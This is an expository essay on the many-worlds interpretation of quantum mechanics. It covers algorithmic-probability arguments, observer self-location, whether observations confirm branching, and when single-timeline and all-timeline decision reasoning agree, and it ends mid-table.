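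Locating an observer in an ordinary large universe takes few bits compared with describing its laws. Hutter estimates that it takes 75 bits to pick out the Sun among all the stars there have ever been, 3 bits to pick out the Earth among the planets, and 33 bits to pick out one person among seven billion, for a total of 111 bits. His rough guess for a program that simulates known physics is 20,000 bytes, or 160,000 bits, though he suspects that the shortest one is perhaps a tenth as long. So slightly simpler laws can easily shorten a theory by more bits than locating one observer in a vast universe adds.

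A many-worlds program can likewise add an address specifying which branch to read. The critics are right that this makes the program longer, but a single-history program with random outcomes needs a similar addition. Its law alone doesn't produce the agent's record either, so it needs a list of how each random event turned out. By Hutter's formula, the list takes |log₂ P| bits, where P is the probability that the theory gives to the record. He counts the added bits against multiverse and single-universe theories alike, and he sees no hard distinction between a universe and a multiverse.

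### Half a bit or a whole bit

Whether the two description lengths are equal depends on how the many-worlds program writes its addresses. Suppose the technician sends in 1,000 particles, each with a weight of 0.9 for "up", and the agent records 900 "ups" and 100 "downs".

One way to write the address is to treat every sequence of readings as one branch and give all branches addresses of equal length. There are 2^1,000 sequences, so each address takes 1,000 bits, or 1 bit per particle.

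The other way is to give high-weight branches shorter addresses. An "up" then costs −log₂ 0.9, or about 0.152 bits, and a "down" costs −log₂ 0.1, or about 3.322 bits. The whole record costs:

(900 × 0.152) + (100 × 3.322) ≈ 469 bits

This is about 0.47 bits per particle. The program can use less than one bit per reading by encoding several readings together. For example, it can write "up, up" as 0, "up, down" as 10, "down, up" as 110 and "down, down" as 111. The first pair occurs 81% of the time, so the average is 1.29 bits per pair, or about 0.65 per reading. Longer groups bring the average down towards 0.47.

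| Program | What it must add to its laws | Bits for this record |
|---|---|---|
| Single history with random outcomes | A list of the outcomes | About 469 |
| Many worlds, addresses by weight | The address of a branch | About 469 |
| Many worlds, equal addresses | The address of a branch | 1,000 |
| Every whole number in binary | A position in the output | About 1,000 |

So needing an address doesn't count against many worlds, provided the addresses follow the weights. Instructions for weighting the branches lengthen the program, but they save about 0.53 bits per particle. If they add 500 bits, the saving makes up for them after roughly 940 particles.

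The calculation explains why an agent who has already seen 900 "ups" should keep expecting them, but not why an agent should expect such a record before the first particle arrives. It is therefore not a derivation of the Born rule. The record in the example is typical only when sequences are weighted. Most of the 2^1,000 sequences contain about 500 "ups", and for one of those the weighted address is about 1,737 bits long, while an equal address is only 1,000.

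The saving also doesn't depend on amplitudes. A program that treats the detector as a biased coin uses the same 0.47 bits per particle, plus only about 5 more bits to state the bias as precisely as 1,000 readings allow. Including quantum mechanics in the program becomes worth the added length when the same laws give the right frequencies for many devices, each of which would otherwise need its own bias.

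Randall (2014), in *An Algorithmic Interpretation of Quantum Probability*, applies Solomonoff's approach to Everett's branches at length. For the Born rule, he relies on a theorem by the mathematician Andrew Gleason rather than offering a new proof. The theorem assumes that an outcome's probability doesn't depend on what else the apparatus could have measured alongside it. Randall argues that this assumption is harmless if one understands probability through programs.

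That leaves the length of the laws themselves. Defenders of many worlds often say that a single-history program is longer, because it has to calculate the same quantum state and then delete the branches nobody sees. But a many-worlds program that prints one record must also pick one outcome at each step and continue from there, so the two may be the same program described differently. *Demystifying Born's rule*, an internet forum post, goes further and argues that every way of doing Solomonoff induction in a splitting universe is equivalent to pilot-wave theory.

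The equivalence is plausible as a count of bits, because the bits that specify which branch to read could instead specify where the particles started. But the agent's record is a single stream in every theory, so a single-history program's ability to print it is no evidence that only one history exists. Theories that change the equations are easier to tell apart. For instance, the Ghirardi–Rimini–Weber model needs extra bits to specify how often particles jump and how narrow their new locations are.

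### Addresses for observers

UDASSA uses program length to assign probabilities to which observer one is. The name combines the "universal distribution", which is Solomonoff's weighting, with the "absolute self-selection assumption". Hal Finney's *Summary of UDASSA* draws on ideas from Wei Dai, Jürgen Schmidhuber and Max Tegmark and treats conscious beings as patterns of information. Under UDASSA, an agent's probability of being a particular observer-moment, a stretch of experience too short to contain any noticeable change, is proportional to the probability that a random program outputs it. Supporters usually assume that the shortest such program describes a universe and then gives the observer-moment's address in it, so each extra bit in the address halves the probability.

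This is attractive if there may be infinitely many observers. Suppose a universe contains endless copies of the agent in rooms numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The agent can't give every room the same probability, because the total would be either zero or infinite. But it can use addresses. In one common code, room 1 takes 1 bit, rooms 2 and 3 take 3 bits each, rooms 4 to 7 take 5 bits each, and so on:

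1/2 + (2 × 1/8) + (4 × 1/32) + … = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1

The code also limits how much an agent should favour crowded universes. Suppose a second universe has equally simple laws but only 1,023 rooms. Under the self-indication assumption, the agent becomes certain that it is in the infinite universe. Under UDASSA, the first 1,023 rooms of the infinite universe carry 1,023/1,024 of its weight, so it is only about 0.1% more probable than the smaller one.

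Another advantage is that the number of observers needn't be definite. Suppose a mind runs on a computer with wires two atoms thick, and someone slowly splits it lengthwise into two working computers. It is hard to say when one mind becomes two. If addresses point to layers of atoms, there are two addresses both before and after the split, so the total weight never changes. The total weight also stays the same when a branch splits.

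However, the room code makes the agent four times as likely to be in room 1 as in room 2, although the copies are exactly alike. Suppose there are only these two rooms, and someone offers each copy a bet that wins $20 in room 1 and loses $50 in room 2. By the weights, the bet is worth:

(0.8 × 20) − (0.2 × 50) = +6

Both copies accept, and together they lose $30 every time. If the weights are degrees of concern instead of probabilities, as some supporters hold, the agent must care less about a copy's pain because its room number takes longer to write. This is harder to accept than caring in proportion to branch weight, because room numbers, like the numbers in Kent's sky, have no effect on anything.

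A supporter can reply that the shortest program probably doesn't use room numbers, but then nobody knows what it does use, and the probabilities depend on it. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, suppose the program picks a waking at random from those in its universe. On heads there is only one waking, so the choice takes no bits, and on tails it takes one bit. The weights are then 1, 1/2 and 1/2, and the probability of heads is 1/2. If the program instead names the day, each of the three wakings takes one bit and the probability of heads is 1/3. In a branching universe, addresses could depend on the branch weights or on the number of distinguishable successors, and UDASSA gives an agent no practical way to find out which.

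UDASSA also raises the puzzle of why the agent is an observer at all, since a program that reads off the state of one electron is presumably much shorter than one that finds a person's experiences. Other theories of self-location assume that the agent is an observer, but UDASSA's supporters hope to get probabilities from program length alone, so the puzzle is harder for them.

UDASSA assigns a weight to every observer-moment, including one that sees "up" and one that sees "down", but it has no rule for which moments belong to an agent's future. An agent therefore can't use these weights alone to predict what will happen to it next.

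### Starting from the observer

The physicist Markus Müller bases his theory on that question. In *Algorithmic Idealism* (2026), he describes a dying patient who has paid a company to scan their brain and run a simulation of it. The patient asks whether they will really wake up in the simulation. The doctor laughs and says that all there is to know is that there is a human being now and there will be a computer running a simulation later. Müller thinks the patient has asked a proper question, and that its answer is a probability.

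His theory has two postulates. The first is that an observer at any moment is only a pattern of information, called a self state. It includes present experience, memories and unconscious information, and it isn't located in any physical world. The second is that the observer's next self state is random, with the probabilities that an ideal method of induction would give.

In the simplest version, a self state is a string of bits, and the next state adds a 0 or a 1. Solomonoff's formula gives the probability of each. Solomonoff's agent uses the formula to predict an unknown world, whereas Müller takes it to give the objective chance of what the agent will experience, with no underlying world. This version assumes that observers never forget, and Müller regards it as preliminary.

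The appearance of a world then needs an explanation. McQueen and Müller report that if some probabilistic world has laws that take K bits to state, there is a chance of at least 2^−K that an observer's experiences will settle into following those laws. Observers are therefore most likely to find themselves in what appears to be a simple world. An observer whose record contains 90% "ups" will usually go on to see "up" with a chance of about 0.9, whether or not any branches exist. Müller says that this isn't an interpretation of quantum mechanics.

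Müller applies the theory to Boltzmann brains, which are brains that form by chance from random matter, with false memories. If the universe lasts long enough, they may vastly outnumber ordinary people with the same experiences. An agent that counts observers should then conclude that it is probably a Boltzmann brain, and that the physics it remembers learning is therefore unreliable. Müller replies that the number of such brains is irrelevant. He argues that the agent should ask what it will experience next, and that, by induction, ordinary experience is more likely than sudden heat and disintegration.

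The difficulty of compressing random noise can't fully explain this. Any particular 100 bits of noise have a tiny probability, but there are 2^100 possible sequences, and their probabilities add up. The explanation depends mainly on whether one short law could account for both the memories and the noise, a point McQueen and Müller make briefly. A law under which life on Earth proceeds normally and then dissolves must also specify when it dissolves. Picking out one moment in a record of a billion bits usually takes about 30 extra bits, which lowers the law's weight by a factor of about a billion.

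### A philosopher tests the theory

Müller and the philosopher Kelvin McQueen wrote their paper as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out exactly where they disagree. McQueen believes in an external physical world and raises two objections.

He first asks what Müller's probabilities are probabilities *of*. If selves exist in addition to self states and jump from one to the next, a relative's self could jump into an unlikely state, and you would be left talking to somebody with no self inside. If a self is only a convenient name for a series of connected states, as Parfit holds, something has to connect them. Parfit relies on a physical world for this, but Müller's states aren't in space or time. Memory can't connect them either, because every possible continuation of a state exists.

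Müller answers that his theory needs self states but not selves. Suppose someone duplicates Alice, then duplicates both copies, and so on for n rounds, producing 2^n equally conscious copies. Alice can use the probability to judge what to expect, though no fact about the world afterwards settles which copy she became. He points out that physicists use quantum probabilities successfully without agreeing on what those probabilities mean.

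The comparison with quantum mechanics is weaker than it looks, because physicists can repeat a measurement thousands of times and check the frequencies together, but nobody can check Alice's private probabilities this way. Müller concedes that his probabilities need more explanation, partly because public experiments can't generally test them.

McQueen's other objection is about information an observer has without knowing it. In an example from Müller's earlier work, an insect crawls towards the edge of a table. Its nervous system may register the edge even if the insect isn't aware of it, so its self state makes a fall likely. A Boltzmann brain's outer layers might likewise register the chaos around it, which would make disintegration the predictable next step.

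Müller replies that in the vast majority of Boltzmann brains, no part of the brain carries information about its surroundings, because the brain and its surroundings are random and independent. This seems a good answer for most Boltzmann brains. But he accepts the wider point that an agent rarely knows its whole self state. Even if the theory is right about the chances, the agent has to estimate them from the part of its self state it can access.

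### What depends on the programming language

Nobody can carry out Solomonoff's calculation in full. It requires running every program to see which ones reproduce the record, and some run forever without printing anything. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify all of them in advance. A short program that has printed nothing for a million years might still print the record later and outweigh all the others. In practice, an agent can only compare a few laws that it is able to write down.

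The weights also depend on the programming language. Suppose the agent compares just two laws, one that makes "up" and "down" equally likely and one that gives "up" a probability of 0.9. In one language, the second law takes 10 more bits to write, so it starts with 1/1,024 of the first law's weight. After 20 readings with 18 "ups", it has about 1.5 times the first law's weight. The agent's probability for "up" is then about 0.74, which makes the original bet worth about −11. In another language, the second law might be 10 bits shorter than the first. The same readings then give "up" a probability of almost 0.9, and the bet is worth +8.

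After 40 readings with 36 "ups", the bet is worth about +8 in both languages. This is why specialists say that the choice of language hardly matters in the long run. Any universal computer can imitate any other using a translation program, so changing the language changes the weights only by a limited factor, which a long enough record outweighs.

But the record can correct a bias that came from the programming language only if it favours one law over the other. If every record is as probable under a single-history program as under a many-worlds program, no number of readings will correct the bias. A programmer could make either "collapse" or "keep every branch" a one-bit command, and the agent's initial preference between the theories would never fade. Similarly, if two copies in rooms 1 and 2 go on having identical experiences, those experiences can't correct an initial bias about which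 room the agent is in.

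## Is what an agent observes evidence that there are many timelines?

Whether past readings favour many worlds over a single-history theory depends on how the agent describes what it has seen.

Suppose the technician resets the device so that "up" and "down" have equal weights. The agent has credence 1/2 in many worlds and 1/2 in a single-history theory in which each reading has a chance of 1/2. It sees the detector read "up". To update, it multiplies its credence in each theory by the probability of the evidence under that theory, then divides each product by the sum of the products.

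If the agent takes its evidence to be that *someone* sees "up", the evidence has a probability of 1/2 in a single history. In many worlds the probability is 1, because an observer on some branch is certain to see "up". The agent's credence in a single history falls to:

(1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/3

If its evidence is instead that *it* sees "up", and this has a probability of 1/2 in both theories, its credence stays the same:

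(1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 1/2

### Evidence that comes too easily

The answer 1/3 is hard to accept because seeing "down" would have led to it too. If many worlds is true, someone is certain to see "down", so the agent would become more confident of many worlds whatever the detector showed. After ten fair measurements, its credence in a single history would be 1/1,025. Bradley (2010), in *Confirmation in a Branching World*, points out that ancient people could have gathered overwhelming evidence for many worlds just by thinking of the idea and watching the weather.

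Starting with a lower credence in many worlds wouldn't help for long, because branches separate very quickly. *Everettian Confirmation and Sleeping Beauty* (Wilson, 2014) estimates that the agent would have to start with a credence well below 10^-20. That amounts to ruling the theory out before looking at any evidence.

A believer in many worlds also can't learn about the particle if she describes her evidence as "someone sees up". Sebens and Carroll imagine an observer who finds two quantum states equally credible, one that gives "up" a weight of 0.9 and one that gives it 0.1. When she sees "up", her credence in the state that favours "up" should rise from 0.5 to 0.9. But someone sees "up" in both states, so if that were her only evidence, her credence should stay at 0.5.

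### An updating rule that uses weights

In *On the Everettian epistemic problem*, Greaves calls the faulty reasoning naive conditionalization. She wants a replacement that works even if an agent about to split is not uncertain about what it will see. Such an agent has no credence in "I will see up" before the measurement, so it can't update in the usual way.

Her rule belongs to an approach she also developed with the philosopher Wayne Myrvold. It uses the weights the agent gives to branches when making decisions. The agent multiplies its credence in many worlds by the weight of each branch. Once it sees "up", it drops every history in which the reading is "down" and rescales its credences in the rest.

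For example, let the device have its original setting, and let the agent also consider a non-quantum theory in which "up" has a chance of only 0.5. If it sees "up", its credences change as follows:

| Theory | Credence before | Weight or chance of "up" | Product | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many worlds | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.32 |
| Collapse | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.32 |
| Non-quantum | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.36 |

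The reading raises the agent's credence in many worlds and in collapse equally. If it had been "down", the agent's credence in each would have dropped to about 0.08. Under this rule, laboratory results support quantum mechanics without favouring either version of it, and different results could have counted against both.

Greaves argues that the agent has to choose before the measurement what to believe after each possible reading. It can't plan to believe one thing if it sees "up" in a branching universe and another if it sees "up" in a single history, because it couldn't tell which it was in. She then argues that the usual justifications for ordinary updating can be adapted to support her rule.

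The Brier score shows how much depends on the weights. In the fair measurement, let c be the credence in a single history that the agent plans to have after an "up". Its expected inaccuracy in that case is:

1/4 × (1 − c)² + 1/4 × c²

The first term covers a single history and the last covers many worlds. Each 1/4 is the agent's credence of 1/2 in that term's theory multiplied by the chance or weight of "up". The sum is lowest at c = 1/2. If the agent instead gave its "up" successor full importance, the last 1/4 would become 1/2 and the sum would be lowest at c = 1/3. The agent therefore avoids automatic support for many worlds only if the importance it gives to its successors adds up to 1.

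Greaves assumes this, relying on Deutsch's and Wallace's arguments about betting. Anyone who rejects those arguments needs another reason to accept her rule.

### How the agent came to see the reading

Bradley thinks ordinary updating works if the agent takes into account how it got its evidence. For example, if fish shorter than six inches slip through a net's mesh, we can't conclude from a catch of longer fish that the lake has no shorter ones.

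He compares many worlds to an urn. If a fair coin lands tails, someone puts one big ball and one small ball in the urn. If it lands heads, they put in one ball, and a second toss decides its size. You then get a small ball. If the ball came out through a hole too narrow for big balls, getting it is evidence for tails, because a small ball was certain to come out after tails but had only a 1/2 chance after heads. If you drew the ball at random, getting it is evidence for neither, because the chance of a small ball was 1/2 either way.

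An agent that reasons from "someone sees up" treats its reading like a ball from the narrow hole. But the hole would then have to let through only whichever result the agent sees, and no selection can be biased towards both "up" and "down" for an observer who sees only one branch. If something did guarantee that the agent would find itself on an "up" branch whenever one existed, seeing "down" would refute many worlds. If nothing favours either branch, the probability that the agent is on the "up" branch is 1/2, the same as the chance of "up" in a single history.

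Wilson accepts this conclusion but finds a gap in the argument. A selection that isn't completely biased towards both readings could still be uneven. Bradley fills the gap with Elga's principle that observers in the same world who can't tell their situations apart should give each situation equal credence. But that principle conflicts with the Born rule when applied to branches of unequal weight. Wilson relies instead on the symmetry between two branches of equal weight. For unequal weights, the agent needs the Born rule, which assigns "up" the same probability in many worlds as in a single history.

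The urn comparison also requires a moment after the split when the agent can wonder which branch it is on. Vaidman and Gao deny that an ordinary measurement provides such a moment, and Adlam and Barandes would object that nothing draws the agent from the two branches. Bradley discusses the agent's beliefs only from that moment on. Greaves starts before the split, so her rule doesn't need such a moment.

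### Does Sleeping Beauty bring the problem back?

Perhaps the agent should become more confident of many worlds as soon as the measurement happens, even before it looks. At that point there are two observers if many worlds is true, and one if there is a single history. If the agent gives equal credence to being each of the three possible observers, its credence in a single history is again 1/3.

Bradley argues that anyone who answers 1/3 in Sleeping Beauty has to accept that what an agent observes is evidence for many worlds. Heads, with one waking, corresponds to a single history, and tails, with two, to many worlds. He thinks evidence for many worlds shouldn't be so easy to get, and he prefers the answer 1/2 in both cases.

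One argument for 1/3 repeats the mistake of naive conditionalization. Suppose Beauty sees a sheet of coloured paper each time she wakes. On heads it is red or blue at random, and on tails she sees red on one day and blue on the other. Red is certain to appear at some point on tails but has a chance of only 1/2 on heads, so seeing red seems to support tails. Seeing blue would seem to support tails for the same reason. But Beauty learns only the colour on *this* waking, and the probability that it is red is 1/2 on both heads and tails. Bradley and Wilson both reject the argument.

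Wilson still answers 1/3, as Elga does, and explains why waking up matters. On Sunday Beauty knew that she had no information about the toss beyond the chances, but she can't be sure of this when she wakes up, because it may be Tuesday, which would mean the coin landed tails. An agent who has made a measurement doesn't lose any such knowledge, because no toss decides whether many worlds is true.

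Bradley (2014) replies to Wilson, in a paper also titled *Everettian Confirmation and Sleeping Beauty*, that chance is irrelevant. Suppose God tossed a fair coin to decide whether to create a universe with one history or one that branches. By Wilson's reasoning, people in that universe should become more confident of branching after each measurement, but not if God had chosen without a coin toss. It is hard to see why this difference should matter to people who start with a credence of 1/2 either way.

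Bradley also defends an odd consequence of his answer, that Beauty should become more confident of heads when she learns that it is Monday. If a crystal ball shows a picture whenever a coin will land heads and stays blank whenever it will land tails, a blank ball is evidence for tails, although it looks like no evidence. Similarly, learning that it was Tuesday would have proved tails, so learning that it is Monday is evidence for heads.

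Bradley seems right that chance makes no difference. But Sleeping Beauty and many worlds may still need different answers, because branch weights provide a better way to distinguish them.

### Two wakings on one branch

Sebens and Carroll give a general formula for agents who may be on different branches or at different times on the same one. Each possible observer gets the weight of her branch, and these weights are then divided by their total. Suppose the device has its original setting, and Beauty wakes once after "up" and twice after "down". The three wakings have weights of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, so when she wakes, her credence in "down" should be:

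(0.1 + 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1) ≈ 0.18

The Born rule gives "down" a probability of 0.1. Sebens and Carroll say that the rule is correct for uncertainty from the measurement, but Beauty is also uncertain because, after "down", she has two indistinguishable wakings on the same branch.

Waking Beauty twice adds to the total weight, but splitting a branch only divides the weight it already had. So in Sebens and Carroll's equal-weight cases, the single waking got 1/3 where the alternative was two wakings and 1/2 where the alternative was a branch that split.

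The same distinction allows someone to answer 1/3 in Sleeping Beauty without accepting that what they observe is automatically evidence for many worlds. After a fair measurement, the agent's two successors each have a weight of 1/2, so their total weight equals that of the one observer in a single history. Sebens and Carroll's formula compares observers within one universe, so extending it to rival theories requires the further assumption that the agent should give a theory extra credence for the total weight of its observers rather than their number. That assumption also handles Bradley's example, since the total weight is the same whether God tossed a coin or chose.

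### The quantum doomsday argument

Counting every observer on every branch has an even stranger consequence. *The Quantum Doomsday Argument* (Wilson, 2017) adapts an older argument that humanity will probably end soon. Suppose the number of humans who ever live will be either twice or ten times the number who have lived so far, and the agent at first finds these equally likely. If it treats itself as a random pick from all humans, its probability of living this early is 1/2 for the smaller total and 1/10 for the larger. Living this early therefore raises the probability of the smaller total from 1/2 to 5/6.

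An agent that keeps splitting can apply this reasoning to its own life. If each branch splits in two every second, a life that ends in ten seconds has about 1,024 times as many stages as one that ends now. If the agent is equally likely to be at any stage on any branch, being alive now favours the shorter life by about 1,000 to 1. Real branching is much faster, so on this assumption anyone who came to believe in many worlds should expect to die almost at once.

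The self-indication assumption cancels the effect by giving the longer life more initial credence, in proportion to its number of stages. But it may also bring back automatic evidence for many worlds, because many worlds would contain far more observers than a single history.

The argument would even settle whether worlds share a past. If worlds are separate from the beginning, each person has as many early stages as late ones, so quantum doomsday no longer follows. There are also far more people in total, and self-indication favors hypotheses with more people. The agent would therefore have reason to prefer separate worlds whether or not it accepts self-indication. Wilson believes in separate worlds on other grounds, but he distrusts an argument that settles a question of metaphysics so quickly.

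He solves this by giving equal credence only to positions within one branch and using the Born rule between branches. The branches at any second have a total weight of 1, however many there are, so ten more seconds of life add no more weight than they would in a single history. The older doomsday argument is about people within one history, so its strength doesn't change.

Wilson treats branches differently because he views them as alternative possible worlds, and Elga's principle applies only within one world. But a reader who rejects this view can still take quantum doomsday as a good reason not to give equal credence to every observer on every branch.

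### Is the existence of life evidence for many histories?

Baxter (2026), in *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?*, considers the existence of life, which may be much less likely than any single reading. Suppose the possible histories that contain life have a total probability of one in a million. If there is a single history, it will probably be lifeless, but if many worlds is true, life is certain to exist on some branch. An agent that starts with a credence of 1/2 in many worlds and updates on the existence of life becomes almost certain of many worlds.

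This resembles the inference from "someone sees up", except that the detector has an observer whichever reading it shows, while nobody observes a lifeless history. Baxter therefore uses no rule for selecting an observer, and says that the argument isn't mainly about where an observer should expect to be. The argument does require the agent to treat the existence of observers as evidence, even though no one could have evidence if there were no observers. It needs only one living observer, so it requires less than the self-indication assumption does.

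Branch weights are a serious problem for the argument. If life has a one-in-a-million chance of arising in a single history, the branches with life have a total weight of one in a million. By Greaves's rule, the existence of life then supports neither theory. Baxter replies that we use weights to work out what a typical observer should expect, which is a different question from why there is any life at all. But a very improbable series of readings also occurs on some branch, and Baxter agrees that observing one shouldn't count as strong evidence for many worlds. An agent who ignores weights for life but uses them for readings needs a clear reason for the difference.

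Life may also be common. Baxter answers that we might then expect to have seen signs of it elsewhere, though the lack of signs is stronger evidence about detectable civilisations than about microbes. If a history has on average 0.01 independent origins of life, a history that contains life has only about a 0.5% chance of containing a second origin. This holds whether there is one history or many, so the lack of signs of other life doesn't favour either view. Baxter also accepts that life, even if rare, could be just as certain to arise in a single history if the universe is infinite.

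*On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) combines evidence from existence with a form of self-sampling. Its rule, Full Indexical Conditioning, multiplies the probability that an observer with exactly Alice's memories exists by the probability that a random pick from all observers would be Alice.

If Alice used only the probability that she exists, she would strongly favour universes with many observers. In one example, she has spent her whole life in a jail cell, and her initial credence about how common life is spans many orders of magnitude. From her existence alone, she becomes 99.9% confident that life arises at more than one in a thousand suitable sites. The random pick removes this effect. Doubling the number of observers doubles the probability that Alice is among them, but halves the probability that she would be picked if she is. These changes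 cancel, leaving only the probability that there is at least one observer.

Brewer and colleagues apply the rule to astronomy, but it also works for branches. Let ε be the tiny probability that any given observer has Alice's other memories. In a single history, the probability that Alice exists and sees "up" is ε/2, and she is the only observer to pick. In many worlds, the probability that she exists on the "up" branch is ε, but the chance of picking her from the two observers is 1/2. The product is ε/2 in both cases, so the reading supports neither theory. In Baxter's case, however, the rule strongly favours many worlds, because at least one observer is certain to exist there.

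| How the agent treats its evidence | Credence in many worlds after a fair "up" | Credence after learning that life exists, if its chance or weight is one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Someone sees it | 2/3 | Almost 1 |
| Self-indication, counting observers on all branches | 2/3 | Almost 1 |
| Existence and an equal pick (Brewer and colleagues) | 1/2 | Almost 1 |
| Branch weights (Greaves) | 1/2 | 1/2 |

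Picking equally among observers fails when branches have unequal weights, just as branch counting does. If the pick includes every observer on every branch, it also leads back to quantum doomsday. Weighting each observer by the weight of their branch would fix both problems, but the agent would still have to decide whether life on a branch with very little weight makes the existence of life certain or only very slightly probable.

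### What credence can an agent carry into a decision?

If each reading is as probable under many worlds as under a single-history theory, no number of readings should change an agent's relative credence in the two. Its credence in many worlds has to rest on other considerations, such as how simple the laws are, how much of physics each theory covers, and whether many worlds can make sense of probability.

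Reasonable agents will weigh these differently. An agent that defers to physicists might start with a probability for many worlds near 15%, the share who favoured it in *Nature*'s survey, while one that accepts Wallace's arguments might start well above 50%.

Suppose an agent settles on 0.3. It might also give a credence of 0.1 to the view that life is extremely rare and that its existence counts as evidence regardless of branch weight. If it averages over whether this view is right, its credence in many worlds becomes at most:

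(0.9 × 0.3) + (0.1 × 1) = 0.37

The true figure would be lower, because a vast universe with a single history could also explain rare life. Any probability from about 0.1 to somewhat above 1/2 seems defensible for an agent deciding today. To move close to 0 or 1, the agent would need evidence that the theories predict differently, such as an experiment that detected a collapse.

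## When does considering one timeline lead to the same choices as considering all of them?

Under certain conditions, the same act is best whether there is one timeline or many, so an agent may still know what to do even if it can't decide how likely the many-worlds view is.

Suppose the agent is deciding whether to insure its house. It owns $10,000 in total, and a fire would leave it with $900. Branches with a total weight of 0.1 will have a fire this year. A policy that covers the whole loss costs $1,164, which is more than the weighted average loss across branches of $910. But a dollar matters more to someone who has few left, so suppose the agent's utility is the square root of the dollars it owns. Its utility is then 100 with $10,000, 30 with $900, and 94 with the $8,836 left after buying the policy.

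The two kinds of reasoning value an act as follows:

One timeline: value of an act = sum of (probability × utility)

All timelines: value of an act = sum of (weight × utility)

If each probability equals the corresponding weight, both formulas give the same results:

No insurance: (0.9 × 100) + (0.1 × 30) = 93

Insurance: (0.9 × 94) + (0.1 × 94) = 94

The agent should buy the policy either way. The two formulas agree on the value of every act, so they also rank any other set of acts in the same order.

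The equivalence depends on the agent using the same numbers in both formulas. Freiberger (2013), in *Playing games in many worlds*, considers a bet on an electron's spin. The agent feels sorry for the successor who loses and gives that branch a weight of 3/4, and so behaves like a believer in a single history who thinks losing has a probability of 3/4. A homeowner who counted one branch with a fire and one without would pay at most $5,775 for the policy, while one who used weights of 0.1 and 0.9 would pay at most $1,351.

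*The Problem of Confirmation in the Everett Interpretation* (2015) calls the numbers in the second formula "quasi-credences". The philosopher David Papineau, whom Price quotes, would skip Wallace's proof that these numbers must equal the squared amplitudes. He thinks a believer in many worlds can stipulate that weights guide decisions, because nobody has a good justification for letting probabilities guide decisions either.

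Without such a link, betting in many worlds looks absurd. May (2003), in *Quantum Decision Theory*, quotes a joke by the philosopher R.I.G. Hughes that if every outcome is certain to occur, one should bet on whichever pays the longest odds. Suppose a bookmaker offers 5 to 1 on "down" when its weight is 0.1, so that a $20 stake wins $100. The bet's weighted average payoff is (0.1 × $100) − (0.9 × $20) = −$8. *Everett's Missing Postulate and the Born Rule* (2019) argues that the mistake of betting on the longest odds becomes clear after thousands of such events. After 1,000 bets, the agent is about $8,000 poorer on branches with almost all the weight. But if every sequence of readings counts equally, the agent is about $40,000 richer on almost all of them. This long-run argument therefore can't persuade someone who doesn't already care about weight.

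### Branches that have already split off

All-timelines reasoning might seem to require the agent to consider branches that separated from its own long ago. Suppose these have a total weight of 0.4, and the agent's counterparts there rent their homes and have a utility of 80. The branches that the agent can still affect have the remaining weight of 0.6:

No insurance: (0.6 × 93) + (0.4 × 80) = 87.8

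Insurance: (0.6 × 94) + (0.4 × 80) = 88.4

The counterparts contribute 32 to both totals, so they can't change which is larger. In general, if W is the total weight of the branches the agent can affect and C is what the others contribute, then:

value over all timelines = W × (value by one-timeline reasoning) + C

W is positive, and neither W nor C depends on the act, so the best act is the same whether or not the agent considers the other branches. Insurance is better by 1 in a single history and by 0.6 in many worlds, so it is also the better choice whatever the agent's credence in many worlds.

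Sean Carroll gives a more tempting case in an extract from his 2019 book, Literary Hub's *If You Existed in Multiple Universes, How Would You Act*. You are about to measure a spin with equal weights for "up" and "down". A philanthropist offers you a million dollars on "up" if you will pay one dollar on "down". You should accept, since the offer is worth about $500,000. Now suppose the philanthropist arrives after you have seen "down", tells you that your counterpart on the other branch is getting the million, and asks for your dollar. Carroll says you should keep it, because you and your counterpart are now different people. The calculation gives the same answer even if you care about both equally. The million adds $500,000 to the total whether or not you pay, and paying subtracts 50 cents. (This assumes that the philanthropist didn't base the other payment on a prediction of what you would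 do.)

The American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky gave similar advice in a 2008 post, *Living in Many Worlds*. He told readers to live in their own world and to treat every world outside their future as part of a "generalized past". Horrible things happened in the twelfth century, but nobody can prevent them now. In the formula, C includes both the twelfth century and the branches that have split off.

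Yudkowsky also relied on what he calls Egan's law, after the science fiction writer Greg Egan: "It all adds up to normality." *[SEQ RERUN] Living in Many Worlds* summarises the post as a warning against building strange philosophies on many worlds. The law is a weaker argument than the comparison with the past, because a correct theory has to agree with what people have observed but could still change which acts are best. For example, Yudkowsky writes in *For The People Who Are Still Alive* that his belief in a very large universe, which rests partly on many worlds, made him care less about creating new people and more about the welfare of those already alive.

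### The everything-list

Years before Yudkowsky's post, members of an online mailing list called the everything-list debated whether knowing that all worlds exist should ever change a rational choice. Wei Dai, whose ideas also contributed to UDASSA, started the list to discuss the idea that all possible universes exist (Dai 1998, *ANNOUNCE: the "everything" mailing list*). The debate followed a 2002 message in which he asked who else was interested in how decision theory applies to that idea (Dai 2002, *decision theory papers*).

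May, who had retired from Intel, thought the existence of other branches shouldn't change his choices. He wrote that he did his best in the only universe he would ever have contact with, and assumed that his counterparts were doing the same in theirs. Causal decision theory judges an act by its effects, and no branch affects another, so he saw no reason under that theory to consider the others. He also pointed out that many worlds makes the same predictions as its rivals, and said that a decision theory that gave different results under many worlds would be an extraordinary discovery.

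May is right about branches that have already separated, but an agent choosing before a split affects the branches of all its successors. It can treat them as one unknown future only because the two formulas give the same result. His argument from predictions is weaker, because two theories can predict the same measurements and still differ about what exists, and an agent may care about things it will never observe.

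Dai replied that May's policy is a special case of considering every branch, because an agent that looks after only its own branch acts just like one that considers them all but gives no value to what happens on the others. On this view, May had described his own values but hadn't shown that rationality requires them.

Readers of *[SEQ RERUN] Living in Many Worlds* later had much the same argument. One claimed that someone who believes in only one world must be able to do any reasoning that uses many worlds, because no observation can distinguish the two views. Another answered with an example that doesn't involve branching. Most people would still care what happens to someone they love aboard a ship that accelerates away until no signal can ever pass between them.

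### What the proof needs

The equivalence holds under four conditions.

| Condition | Why the proof needs it | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Value adds up across branches | The total is a weighted sum | The agent wants its successors to be equally well off |
| Splitting in itself is neutral | Otherwise an act could be better just because it causes more splitting | The agent counts its successors |
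| The act neither affects nor is correlated with what happens on other branches | C has to be the same for every act | Someone on another branch pays according to a prediction of the act |
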